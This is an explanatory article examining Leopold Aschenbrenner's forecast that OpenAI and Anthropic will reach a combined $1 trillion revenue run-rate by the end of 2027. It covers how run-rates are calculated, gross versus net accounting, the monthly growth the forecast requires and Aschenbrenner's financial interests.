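# Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast that AI labs will reach a $1 trillion revenue run-rate by the end of 2027

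## The letter and what it forecasts

In a letter to investors dated 24 November 2026, the hedge fund manager Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that AI labs' combined revenue will exceed a rate of $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. In practice, the labs are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Their combined rate in autumn 2026 was about $149 billion a year. To reach $1 trillion in fourteen months, it would have to grow almost sevenfold, which the news site Implicator.ai calculates as about 14.6% a month.

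The trillion is a revenue run-rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. It is usually calculated by multiplying the latest month's revenue by twelve (Willison, 2026). So the forecast comes true if the two labs together sell a little over $83 billion of AI in December 2027. With steady growth from the autumn level, their revenue for the whole calendar year would be around $500 billion, so the annual accounts would not show whether the forecast had come true.

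OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner, a researcher now in his mid-twenties, in April 2024. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay predicting artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do any intellectual job a person can) by 2027. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025) recounts how the essay went viral and how he made it the investment thesis of a hedge fund with the same name. Fortune (2026) reports that the fund's early backers included the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross and the two founders of the payments company Stripe. *AI Is Now Building Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the fund opened in November 2024 with just over $100 million, held more than $4 billion by the start of 2026, and then grew about tenfold by June.

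The 2024 essay also contained a revenue forecast, the nearest thing to a track record on this question. Aschenbrenner expected a run-rate of $100 billion by mid-2026. *How did Leopold do* (2026), a review of the essay's predictions that its poster had Claude carry out in March 2026, lists this as his clearest miss, since the best figure at the time was $60 billion. But the review was done a few months before the forecast came due, and by late July OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run-rate of about $120 billion, some 60% of it Anthropic's (Axios, 2026). The combined total exceeds his forecast, although Anthropic alone falls short at roughly $72 billion. By either measure he was off by less than a factor of two. That is a decent result for a two-year forecast, but an error of the same size in the $1 trillion forecast could leave the labs only just above $500 billion at the end of 2027.

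### How the letter became public

Aschenbrenner addressed the 167-page letter, the fund's fifth, to its investors. Anissa Gardizy and Peter Rudegeair of *The Wall Street Journal* broke the story on 25 November, reporting the fund's losses. A stock analyst later posted the full text online, as Truman Dickerson reported for *Business Insider*. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) describes both events. The letter had been circulating among investors since Friday 27 November, Faisal writes, but it became widely discussed over the weekend, after a summary went viral on X.

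Much of the public argument is therefore about summaries of the letter. The *Journal* and *Business Insider* worked from the letter itself. The Next Web, which published Dina's article, had not reviewed the letter independently and relied on those two publications and the Israeli site CTech. Some of the fullest accounts are Chinese. 虎嗅网's *SALP Letter 5与冯骥长文同周发布* (2026), on the business site Huxiu, goes through the leaked copy claim by claim and adds a sceptical note to each. 晓静's *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (2026), written for Tencent's technology desk, also covers the letter at length.

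The revenue forecast is one part of a much larger argument. Aschenbrenner holds that AI has begun to speed up AI research, that 2027 will bring roughly three years' worth of progress, and that "full-on superintelligence" will follow in 2028. He expects more than 400 S&P 500 companies to end up with limited value. The revenue forecast is more modest than these claims and easier for outsiders to check.

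### Three revenue claims

Reports often conflate three statements of different strength. Aschenbrenner forecasts that the labs' combined revenue run-rate will exceed $1 trillion by the end of 2027. He also writes of Anthropic "plausibly approaching $1T on its own", which describes a good outcome rather than the expected one. His base case for Anthropic is reportedly a run-rate of $600 billion to $780 billion at the same date.

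The three claims are roughly consistent. If Anthropic lands in its base-case range, OpenAI has to supply the remaining $220 billion to $400 billion for the total to reach $1 trillion. If Anthropic nearly reaches $1 trillion alone, OpenAI's revenue hardly affects whether the total gets there. But quoting $1 trillion as Aschenbrenner's forecast for Anthropic mistakes his optimistic remark for his central estimate.

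The base case deserves less trust than the $1 trillion forecast, because several accounts report the forecast in similar terms, while the base case comes from 虎嗅网, whose list contains visible errors. One entry describes 50,000 people in the letter as lab employees and compares their output with that of Apple's staff. Another describes the same 50,000 as heavy users of Claude, which makes far more sense. The article also says Aschenbrenner has a philosophy degree from Oxford, whereas Fortune says he graduated from Columbia. A range as specific as $600 billion to $780 billion is unlikely to be invented, but the article may misstate exactly what it means in the letter.

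"AI labs" could cover more than two companies. 凤凰网's *“AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026), on the news portal ifeng, names only OpenAI and Anthropic, as does 虎嗅网. 晓静 refers to "OpenAI、Anthropic等" frontier labs, where 等 can mean "and others" or simply close the list. Adding up just these two is common practice. Axios did it in July, and so does the research group Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*, which puts the pair at $100 billion a year. The same article cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion, so other sellers are clearly not negligible. Counting more of them would make the trillion easier to reach. Counting only the two labs is therefore the stricter test, and figures exist for both.

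### What investors expect of Anthropic

Investors reportedly expect Anthropic's run-rate to be between $120 billion and $200 billion at the end of 2027. Aschenbrenner's base case is between three and six and a half times that.

The sources disagree about whose expectation this is. 凤凰网 attributes it to the buy side, meaning the funds that purchase shares and mostly keep their models private. 虎嗅网 calls it a sell-side consensus, which would mean estimates from analysts at banks and brokers. The buy-side reading looks more likely. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic went public on 19 November, five days before the date on the letter. Analysts at the banks that run a listing customarily hold back their research for some weeks afterwards, so there can hardly have been a published consensus to cite. This is not conclusive, because those analysts do talk to large investors before a listing.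 Neither article names a bank or a fund, and both may have taken the range from Aschenbrenner, who has an interest in showing that the market expects too little.

The bottom of the range also looks odd beside an earlier report. Over the summer, R&D World mentioned a $120 billion "year-end" run-rate that Anthropic's investors were reportedly modelling. If "year-end" meant the end of 2026, the most cautious investors now expect at the end of 2027 what others had expected a year earlier. It is also possible that someone misreported the year.

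At least one outside forecast falls between the two camps. In mid-2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis thought Anthropic might reach $300 billion by the end of 2027, according to 许 in *SemiAnalysis：Anthropic三季度利润将突破10亿美元*. SemiAnalysis assumed that Anthropic would keep adding about $15 billion of run-rate a month. The table shows the average monthly increase needed to reach each figure from Anthropic's $81 billion in October 2026.

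| Anthropic's run-rate at end-2027 | Whose figure | Multiple of October's $81 billion | Average increase per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120–200 billion | Investors, as 凤凰网 reports | 1.5–2.5 | $3–8.5 billion |
| $300 billion | SemiAnalysis, as 许 reports | 3.7 | $16 billion |
| $600–780 billion | Aschenbrenner's base case, as 虎嗅网 reports | 7.4–9.6 | $37–50 billion |
| Near $1 trillion | Aschenbrenner's "plausibly" | about 12 | about $66 billion |

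Anthropic announced in May that its run-rate had passed $47 billion. From then to October it added roughly $7 billion a month, less than half of what SemiAnalysis had assumed. The investors' range implies that Anthropic will add about as much each month as it did over the summer, or less. That would be a real change for a company whose run-rate grew from $1 billion in early 2025 to $9 billion at the end of that year. Aschenbrenner's base case requires average monthly additions five to seven times as large as the summer's, with most of the increase coming late in 2027 if growth compounds.

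Anthropic's accounts are not enough to show whether the investors' range or Aschenbrenner's higher figure is right. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, projected the company's revenue for the coming year from its stock-market filing. Carrying the third quarter's slowdown forward gave about $82 billion, while the slowest of eight growth rates measured from the filing gave about $193 billion. These are full-year totals, and a company that is still growing fast ends the year with a run-rate well above its revenue for that year. So the investors' range makes sense only if something like the recent slowdown lasts. Aschenbrenner has some reason to call the range cautious, but six quarters of data are too few to show that it is wrong, let alone that the right answer is three times higher.

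People outside the fund took notice because of that gap. The Economist's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* (2026) treats the letter as a summary of how far the views of Silicon Valley and Wall Street have diverged.

### Aschenbrenner's interests

Aschenbrenner profits if other people come to share his view of Anthropic, his fund's largest private holding. According to 凤凰网, the fund first invested in early 2025 and the stake has risen about 14.8 times since. 虎嗅网 values it at about $5 billion. 晓静 notes that the fund's disclosed stock-market holdings were only $1.58 billion on 30 September. Aschenbrenner's wife, Avital Balwit, is also chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (Prajan, 2026, *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*).

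He was writing to investors whose fund had just fallen 65% after fees in the third quarter, though it was still up 88.5% for the year through September because it had gained 439% in the first half. A dollar invested in January had become $5.39 by the end of June, and the 65% loss reduced that to $1.89. The losses came in July, when AI stocks dropped and the fund, which had borrowed heavily to buy them, had to sell most of its public portfolio to the investment firm Citadel. The stocks rebounded soon afterwards. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor known for his work on valuation, blamed the bet on AI less than the oversized positions the fund took out of conviction, 虎嗅网 reports.

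None of this makes the forecast false, but it is a reason to rely on Aschenbrenner's word less for some parts than for others. Anthropic's past revenue figures come from the company's announcements and its regulatory filing, so his stake cannot have biased them. But he chose which trend to extend and how far, and his financial interests and convictions both favor the same conclusion. His wife's post is a reason to expect him to view Anthropic warmly, but it isn't evidence that he knows the company's unpublished figures.

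There is some reason to suspect that the letter is a sales pitch, but less than one might think. The fund is not taking new money for now, according to Dina, and a stock analyst put the full text online. Still, a manager who has lost 65% in a quarter has good reason to give his remaining investors a grand account of what comes next. The size of the Anthropic stake suggests that he believes what he wrote, though he also believed what he had written in July, when the fund nearly collapsed.

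The summer's losses are weak evidence about AI revenue in either direction. Share prices fell and lenders wanted their money, which can happen to a fund whether or not its view of the technology is right. The 88.5% gain is no better as evidence, because it came from a rise in certain stock prices, while the forecast is about what customers will pay two AI companies in one particular month.

凤凰网 reported that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic, first mocked the fund on X, then wrote some hours later that Aschenbrenner was right about superintelligence and robots but that timing matters enormously on a volatile exponential curve. Musk was talking about investments, but timing also matters for the revenue forecast. If the labs reached a $1 trillion run-rate in 2029, the forecast would be wrong even though most of Aschenbrenner's reasoning might still hold.

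## How the two labs count their revenue

A run-rate has no official definition. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that a company can scale up its revenue from a quarter, a month or even a single day. OpenAI declined to tell her how it calculates its run-rate.

Anthropic has published how it calculates its revenue run-rate in its S-1, the registration document that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. According to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026), Anthropic multiplies its monthly subscription fees by 12. It then adds the last 28 days of charges to customers who pay for what they use, multiplied by 13.

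Suppose a lab has ten million subscribers paying $20 a month, which comes to $2.4 billion a year. If its metered customers spent $300 million over the last 28 days, they add $3.9 billion at an annual rate, and the lab's run-rate is $6.3 billion. Unlike a calendar month, a 28-day period always contains four of each weekday, so an extra weekend cannot make revenue look weak.

The metered part is the less stable of the two. A customer that spends $100 million on a one-off project adds $1.3 billion to the run-rate, but only for four weeks.

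Anthropic seems to have kept the same formula as it grew. In May, months before the public filing, Willison quoted a Reuters column that cited an unnamed source for the same two multiplications. So Anthropic's figures of $47 billion in May and $81 billion in October are probably comparable.

### A day, a month or a quarter

When a company is growing, a run-rate based on a shorter recent period is usually higher, because it leaves out the smaller sales of earlier weeks. If a lab sells $4 billion in October, $4.4 billion in November and $4.84 billion in December, its run-rate is $53 billion based on four times the quarter's revenue, or $58 billion based on twelve times December's. Both figures are correct, but the first reflects sales around mid-November and the second around mid-December.

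A run-rate based on a single day is much less reliable. OpenAI's advertising business reportedly has a run-rate of $3 billion, extrapolated from Cyber Monday alone. That implies about $8.2 million of advertising sold on one of the busiest online shopping days of the year. If an ordinary day brings in half as much, a run-rate based on that day would be $1.5 billion.

Holidays could also affect the run-rate at the end of 2027, the forecast's deadline. Anthropic's window for 31 December 2027 will start on 4 December and include Christmas, when many offices are closed. The company warns in its filing that holidays can move the figure. If usage fell by a fifth over the last ten days of the year, the metered part of the run-rate would be about 7% lower. On a total near $1 trillion, that could be as much as $70 billion, almost as much as Anthropic's whole run-rate today.

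### Gross and net

Both labs sell some of their AI through cloud companies, which bill the customer and keep part of the money. Suppose a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $30. On a gross basis, the lab records $100 of revenue and a $30 expense. On a net basis, it records $70 of revenue. The lab ends up with $70 either way, but its reported revenue is 43% larger on the gross basis.

Anthropic reports revenue gross, including its partners' share of sales, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). Both methods comply with GAAP, the standard US accounting rules. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor cited by Mills, says the choice depends on how each company sees its role in the sale, including who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering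 the product.

Both methods count direct sales the same way, so the distortion depends on how much each lab sells through partners and how much of that revenue the partners keep.

### Why OpenAI has two figures

On 29 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. Nine days later, Reuters reported, citing a source, that OpenAI had told investors its annualized revenue for September was almost $50 billion (*OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, carried by KSL).

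OpenAI's two revenue figures differ because they use different accounting methods, not because its business shrank. The $50 billion follows OpenAI's own method. The higher figure, more exactly $68 billion, was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the two companies. Only the $68 billion is comparable with Anthropic's $81 billion, and the two add up to the starting total of about $149 billion. Adding $81 billion and $50 billion gives $131 billion, but that mixes Anthropic's gross revenue with OpenAI's net revenue. Epoch AI's combined series mixes them in the same way, as Epoch AI acknowledges in a note.

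OpenAI's figure is for the end of September and Anthropic's is for 31 October. The one-month gap matters little if OpenAI's run-rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, as *The Wall Street Journal* reported.

The $68 billion is still the weakest number in the starting total. If partners keep the whole $18 billion difference, more than a quarter of what customers spend on OpenAI's products must pass through partners, even if they keep every dollar they handle. If they keep only half of what they handle, more than half of customer spending must pass through them. That is possible, but OpenAI has not published the calculation, and it isn't clear who made it. Mills traces the figure to information shared with investors, while the headline of Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, attributes the gap to the investors themselves.

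Dina also mentions a second $70 billion figure, from a Bloomberg report that OpenAI expected to reach that run-rate by the end of 2026. This looks like a net figure. Steady growth from $50 billion in September to $70 billion in December would pass through about $63 billion at the end of November. That is close to the target of about $62.5 billion implied by the *Journal*'s report that OpenAI's actual $50 billion was about 20% below internal expectations. So OpenAI had apparently hoped that its net run-rate would reach, by December, roughly the figure that headlines in September said it had already reached.

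### Checking the run-rates against revenue

Readers can check Anthropic's run-rate against the revenue in its filing. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, did not include third-quarter results. The company added them a week later in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $11.6 billion the quarter before and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The second amendment, on 10 November, added the $81 billion run-rate.

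Anthropic cautions investors that its run-rate is not a substitute for GAAP revenue, is not a forecast and has not been independently verified. The run-rate can include revenue from customers who Anthropic later finds broke its usage policies. The company also expects run-rate growth to slow, possibly sharply.

Third-quarter revenue was $16.956 billion, or $67.8 billion a year when multiplied by four. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, credits Bloomberg with an earlier quarterly figure of $16.8 billion, which gives about $67 billion a year. Ehsan calculates that the run-rate on 30 September was about $71 billion, roughly 5% higher than the annualized third-quarter figure.

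Timing accounts for nearly all of that gap. The midpoint of the quarter is in mid-August, a month before the midpoint of the last 28 days of September, and Anthropic's revenue was growing by about 5% a month. Gross versus net counting doesn't contribute to the gap, because Anthropic counts both figures gross.

An earlier quarter gives a similar result. Anthropic's late-May run-rate of $47 billion was calculated from 28 days of revenue centered on the middle of the second quarter, so it should be close to four times that quarter's revenue. Revenue for the quarter was $11.555 billion, and four times that is $46.2 billion.

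The quarterly figure also supports a leaked July run-rate of $65 billion for Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue run rate tops $65bn, a source says* cites one unnamed person for the number and advises readers to treat it with caution. But the average of $65 billion in July and $71 billion in September is $68 billion, almost exactly what the quarter's revenue implies. Axios's July estimate of roughly $72 billion was therefore probably too high.

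The October figure has not yet been tested in this way. Anthropic's run-rate rose by $10 billion that month, which requires only about $770 million of extra metered sales in 28 days. Mowshowitz mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter. If so, part of the October rise may be due to people returning from their holidays. The fourth-quarter accounts will show whether the rise lasted.

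OpenAI does less well on the same test. It told investors that third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, up nearly 50%, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. That annualizes to $40 billion, and OpenAI's September run-rate of $50 billion is 25% higher. Anthropic's gap was only 5%, though its revenue grew by almost the same percentage in the quarter.

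Late growth could explain some of this, but hardly all of it. OpenAI's enterprise sales reportedly more than doubled between July and the end of September. But a run-rate of $50 billion means about $4.2 billion of revenue in September, which leaves $5.8 billion for July and August together, or about $35 billion a year. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's run-rate was higher than that in August, at more than $40 billion.

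OpenAI may calculate its run-rate differently. According to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, the company adds income from active subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use over the year. If that projection assumes growing usage, the run-rate is partly a forecast. OpenAI might also be extrapolating from the last days of the month, and the leaked figures are round numbers. Revenue for October to December should help show whether the run-rate is accurate. If the run-rate stays at $50 billion throughout the quarter, revenue should be about $12.5 billion, and a much lower result would mean that the run-rate overstates OpenAI's sales.

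### Filings and leaks

Anthropic's figures are mostly better documented than OpenAI's. Share buyers can sue a company that misstates its results in a prospectus, while an unnamed source risks very little. But even the third-quarter revenue in Anthropic's filing is unaudited, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

| Figure | Period or date | Basis | Origin |
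|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic revenue, $16.956 billion | Third quarter of 2026 | Gross | SEC filing, unaudited |
| Anthropic run-rate, $81 billion | 31 October | Gross | SEC filing, Anthropic's own measure |
| Anthropic run-rate, $71 billion | 30 September | Gross | Ehsan's calculation |
| Anthropic run-rate, $65 billion | July | Gross | One unnamed source |
| OpenAI revenue, $10 billion | Third quarter of 2026 | Probably net | Investor briefing, through an unnamed source |
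| OpenAI run-rate, about $50 billion | September | Net | Investor briefing, through unnamed sources |
| OpenAI run-rate, $68 billion | End of September | Gross | Conversion for investors, through unnamed sources |
| OpenAI run-rate, about $50 billion | End of November | Probably net | Unnamed sources in *The Wall Street Journal* |

### What would count as $1 trillion

The required growth of 14.6% a month is calculated from the gross total of $149 billion, so the $1 trillion target should be counted gross too. The $83 billion of sales needed in December 2027 therefore includes the share that cloud partners keep.

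Headlines may not use the gross total. If the labs keep reporting as they do now, and both their shares of the total and OpenAI's ratio of gross to net stay the same, a gross total of $1 trillion would appear as about $880 billion. Someone who added the two announced figures would think the forecast had failed. For those figures to add up to $1 trillion, customers would have to spend at an annual rate of about $1.14 trillion. Counting both labs' revenue net would be an even stricter test, though how much stricter depends on how much Anthropic's partners keep.

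Multiplying a quarter's revenue by four will also understate the run-rate at the end of that quarter. If the labs grow at exactly the required rate and reach a $1 trillion run-rate in December 2027, their combined gross revenue for the last quarter will be about $220 billion. That is $880 billion a year, even though the forecast will have been correct.

### When the figures are due

Anthropic (2026) announced that its registration took effect on 18 November, so it now has to report to the SEC regularly. It registered as a "non-accelerated filer", the category with the longest deadlines. Under the SEC's long-standing rules, these companies must publish audited accounts within 90 days of the end of their financial year, so Anthropic's 2026 accounts are due by 31 March 2027. Unaudited quarterly reports should follow from mid-May. For 2027, Anthropic will almost certainly be in the category for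 the largest companies, which have 60 days, so those audited accounts would be due by 29 February 2028. No rule requires Anthropic to keep publishing a run-rate.

OpenAI is still private and has no such deadlines. Forlini reports that it plans to go public in 2027. It would then have to publish audited accounts and explain how it counts partner sales. If the listing slips into 2028, estimates of OpenAI's part of the total may still depend on leaks at the end of 2027.

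## The monthly growth the forecast requires

To get from $149 billion to $1 trillion, the two labs must multiply their combined run-rate by 1,000 / 149, or about 6.7. That is an increase of 571%, but dividing 571% by fourteen months gives the wrong monthly rate, because each month's growth builds on the growth of earlier months. The constant rate that leads from one total to the other is

g = (target / base)^(1/months) − 1

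To reach $1 trillion by 31 December 2027, the combined run-rate would have to grow 6.7-fold from its level on 31 October 2026, fourteen months earlier. The fourteenth root of 6.7 is about 1.146, so the required growth is about 14.6% a month, as Implicator.ai calculated.

Revenue growing at that rate doubles every 5.1 months and, coincidentally, multiplies by 5.1 over a year. 凤凰网 describes the forecast as roughly sevenfold growth in about a year, which makes it sound harder than it is, because fitting the same growth into twelve months would take a higher rate of 17.2% a month.

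### The path to $1 trillion

The table shows how the total would grow at a constant 14.6% a month. The figures are calculated from that rate and are not targets from Aschenbrenner's letter.

| Date | Combined run-rate | Added since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2026 | $149 billion | – |
| 31 December 2026 | $196 billion | $47 billion |
| 31 March 2027 | $294 billion | $98 billion |
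| 30 June 2027 | $442 billion | $148 billion |
| 30 September 2027 | $665 billion | $223 billion |
| 31 December 2027 | $1,000 billion | $335 billion |

On this path, the labs add about $22 billion to their run-rate in November 2026, nearly as much as they added in all of 2025, and $127 billion in December 2027. Almost two-thirds of the increase comes after June 2027, so a run-rate of $442 billion at the end of that month would be on schedule even though it is less than half the target.

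The labs will probably miss the first checkpoint, $196 billion at the end of 2026. They would have to add $47 billion in November and December, and Forlini reports that OpenAI's run-rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier. If the total ends 2026 at $165 billion instead, the labs will need to grow 16.2% a month throughout 2027. Over the fourteen months from November 2026 through December 2027, a single month without growth would raise the rate needed in the other thirteen to 15.8%, and three such months would raise the rate needed in the other eleven to 18.9%.

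Missing a checkpoint would not refute the forecast, though. The 14.6% is an average, and Aschenbrenner expects AI progress to speed up during 2027, so he presumably doesn't expect revenue to grow at the same rate every month. If the total grew by 8% a month until the end of March 2027, reaching about $219 billion, it could still reach $1 trillion by growing 18.4% a month over the next nine months.

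### Other starting points

The starting total is uncertain, so this table shows how the required rate changes with it. Implicator.ai calculated the rate in the first row. The other rates are new calculations with the same formula.

| Starting total | Starting date | Months left | Required monthly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $149 billion, both labs gross | 31 October 2026 | 14 | 14.6% |
| $131 billion, OpenAI net and Anthropic gross | 31 October 2026 | 14 | 15.6% |
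| $139 billion, both labs gross | 30 September 2026 | 15 | 14.1% |
| About $200 billion, the whole generative AI market | End of August 2026 | 16 | 10.6% |

The $131 billion counts OpenAI at the net figure of almost $50 billion reported by KSL, so it is the right base only for someone who plans to add up the labs' announced figures at the end of 2027.

The $139 billion total combines OpenAI's September figure with Ehsan's estimate of $71 billion for Anthropic on the same date. The required monthly growth rate is then slightly lower because the labs have an extra month to grow.

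None of this changes the required growth rate much. Using Mills's rounder figure of nearly $70 billion for OpenAI, the rate is 14.5% a month. It would fall by a full percentage point only if the labs had started from about $168 billion, which is $19 billion more than the best estimate. On any reasonable reading of their accounts, the two labs would need to grow by between 14% and 16% a month.

The required growth rate depends more on the deadline. The labs would need to grow 11.9% a month to reach $1 trillion by the end of March 2028, and only 10.0% a month to reach it by the end of June 2028. Someone who expects the same revenue six months later than Aschenbrenner does is therefore forecasting much slower growth.

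The whole-market row has the easiest target, but it tests a different forecast, that revenue from all generative AI will reach $1 trillion a year. It starts from Exponential View's estimate of nearly $200 billion a year, of which OpenAI and Anthropic made up a little over half. If they kept the same share, their combined run-rate would be only about $525 billion when the whole market reached $1 trillion.

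The market estimate is also uncertain. Exponential View's more specific figure for June was about $175 billion, after removing double counting, such as when an app company pays a lab for AI and then charges its own customers for it. Starting from that figure, the forecast requires growth of 10.2% a month. With either estimate, the market as a whole could reach $1 trillion even if OpenAI and Anthropic fell far short.

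### How fast the labs have grown so far

The most useful record for comparison is Epoch AI's series of the two labs' combined run-rate since the start of 2024. Using the total removes one distortion, because some of Anthropic's growth came from overtaking a larger rival, and sales that move from one lab to the other don't change the total.

The annual growth figures below for 2024, 2025 and early 2026 come from Epoch AI. The monthly rates, the figures for late 2026 and the last column are calculated from those. The last column shows what the total would be at the end of 2027 if it grew from $149 billion at each rate.

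| Period | Combined run-rate | Growth at an annual rate | Growth per month | Total at end-2027 at this pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.1 billion to $6.5 billion | 3.1 times | 9.9% | $560 billion |
| 2025 | $6.5 billion to $30 billion | 4.7 times | 13.8% | $910 billion |
| January to August 2026 | $30 billion to $105 billion | 7.5 times | 18.3% | $1,560 billion |
| August to October 2026 | $105 billion to $131 billion | About 2.5–2.8 times | 8–9% | $440–500 billion |
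| Required by the forecast | $149 billion to $1 trillion | 5.1 times | 14.6% | $1,000 billion |

The required pace is a little faster than the two companies' growth in 2025 and well below their growth in the first part of 2026. If they returned to their 2025 pace, they would reach $1 trillion in January 2028, about three weeks after the forecast's deadline. A reader who saw only the first three rows could reasonably think the forecast is cautious.

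The 7.5 figure is uncertain because it extrapolates about seven and a half months of growth to a full year, which makes it very sensitive to the dates used. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) dates Anthropic's part of the $105 billion to the end of July. OpenAI's $40 billion comes from an internal message that co-founder Greg Brockman sent in August. The annual rate would be 8.6 times if the whole $105 billion dated from the end of July, and 6.5 times if it dated from the end of August.

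The 7.5 figure is also somewhat inflated because Epoch AI's series counts Anthropic's revenue gross and OpenAI's net, so the total rises faster when Anthropic's share of it grows. If OpenAI's revenue is also counted gross, assuming it was always 36% above net revenue as in September, the figure falls to about 6.4. That is still above the 5.1 the forecast requires.

The slowdown is a bigger problem for the forecast than either of these. Epoch AI had already seen signs of it in August. The labs' combined run-rate nearly doubled in the first quarter, to a reported total of about $55 billion at the end of March, but then took around four months to nearly double again. Monthly growth fell from about 22% to between 15% and 18%. Epoch AI warns against taking these calculations literally, since the dates and amounts behind them are uncertain, and notes that even the slower doubling was faster than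 in 2025.

Growth slowed much more after Epoch AI's series ended. The $131 billion total, which counts OpenAI net, is the right one for extending that series to October because it mixes net and gross figures in the same way. It implies growth of 8–9% a month since August, depending on the exact date of the $105 billion total. Counting OpenAI gross on both dates gives practically the same rate. In the latest period for which figures are available for both labs, the total grew at not much more than half the required pace, and a little more slowly than in 2024.

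The slowdown covers only three months, part of which fell in summer. Anthropic's growth picked up in October, so different start and end dates would make the slowdown look milder or worse. But the company's accounts also show growth slowing, as the run-rates do. Its revenue rose by more than 140% in the second quarter, according to Axios, and by 47% in the third, which Nolan reported as a slowdown.

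That 47% is close to what the forecast requires, because 14.6% a month compounds to 50% a quarter. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue also reportedly grew by nearly 50%. But both figures include much of the spring's fast growth, so they don't show that the labs are on track. Comparing one quarter's revenue with the previous quarter's measures growth between the middles of the two quarters, in this case from mid-May to mid-August. If the labs keep growing at 8% a month, their quarterly revenue growth will drop to about 26%.

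### One surge or several

Whether growth will pick up again depends on why it was so fast in early 2026. Josh You and Lynette Bye give two interpretations of the figures and don't choose between them in the Epoch AI newsletter that published the series. The newsletter is for more opinionated articles, and Epoch AI attributes the views in this one to the writers rather than to the organization.

On one reading, the surge was temporary. Late in 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and around then coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, became good enough for many companies to pay heavily for them. Revenue rose sharply as those companies adopted the agents. It would then follow an S-curve, which starts slowly, steepens, and levels off once most of the likely customers have adopted the product.

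You and Bye cite OpenAI's earlier growth as a precedent. OpenAI's revenue was about $28 million in 2022, when its main product was GPT-3, a language model that few people outside the software industry used. ChatGPT and then GPT-4 raised revenue to $1 billion a year in 2023, and growth slowed to about threefold in 2024. If coding agents follow the same pattern, the slowdown since August could be the start of a longer period of slower growth rather than a summer dip.

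On the other reading, AI will keep passing thresholds like this one, and each will start a new S-curve before the last has flattened. You and Bye suggest two candidates: agents that can carry out large projects, and agents that can do white-collar work well beyond coding. Overlapping S-curves can look like steady exponential growth for years, and the growth ends only when no thresholds remain.

The disagreement is partly about the roles of AI progress and of diffusion, which is the spread of existing AI to more users and uses. Diffusion usually slows after a few years as a product runs out of new customers, but progress can continue for longer. If each improvement in AI opens up a new group of uses that then spreads over its own period, revenue can keep growing quickly for as long as AI keeps improving. If customers mostly want what AI can already do, better models will add less revenue.

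Both readings fit the data up to August, so past growth cannot show which is right, but they imply different growth in 2027. If there is only one surge, monthly growth should keep falling gradually from 8–9%, and the total will end 2027 well below $500 billion. If another threshold is close, growth could recover suddenly, as it did at the start of 2026.

If the labs grow by 8% a month until the end of March 2027, they will then need to grow by 18.4% a month for nine months to reach $1 trillion, which is almost exactly their pace from January to August 2026. So the forecast more or less requires them to repeat that surge and keep it going slightly longer, starting from about $219 billion instead of $30 billion. The 2026 surge added $75 billion to their run-rate, and a repeat would have to add about $780 billion.

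In You and Bye's description of rapid growth over the next year, the labs' combined revenue passes $300 billion a year by August 2027. They write that if this happens and AI also keeps improving quickly until then, AI will eventually be a trillion-dollar industry even if the technology stops improving at that point. On Aschenbrenner's path, the labs pass $300 billion in early April and reach about $580 billion by the end of August. The labs could therefore have a year that You and Bye would consider remarkable and still be far behind his schedule.

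The labs' revenue growth must slow at some point as they get larger. You and Bye expect a maturing industry to go from tripling every year to doubling, then to growth of 50%, and eventually to the 20–30% of today's large technology companies. They calculate, "very naively", that continued tripling would make AI revenue as large as the current world economy in about six years. At the 14.6% a month that Aschenbrenner's forecast requires, revenue would grow from $1 trillion to that size in about three years. His forecast needs this pace to last only until the end of 2027. Growth that fast can only be temporary, and given the autumn figures, it may already be over.

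### What Aschenbrenner forecast in 2024

Aschenbrenner previously extrapolated OpenAI's revenue in "Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster", chapter IIIa of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He started from reports that the company's run-rate had doubled in six months, from $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024, which is growth of about 12% a month. If the trend held, he wrote, the run-rate would reach about $10 billion by late 2024 or early 2025.

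He then asked when a big technology company would reach a $100 billion run-rate from AI. His examples were Google, Microsoft and Meta, not the labs. He assumed a $10 billion run-rate in early 2025 that doubled every six months, which put the milestone in mid-2026. He called this a very naive extrapolation, and in the chapter's opening summary he described the milestone only as plausible by about 2026.

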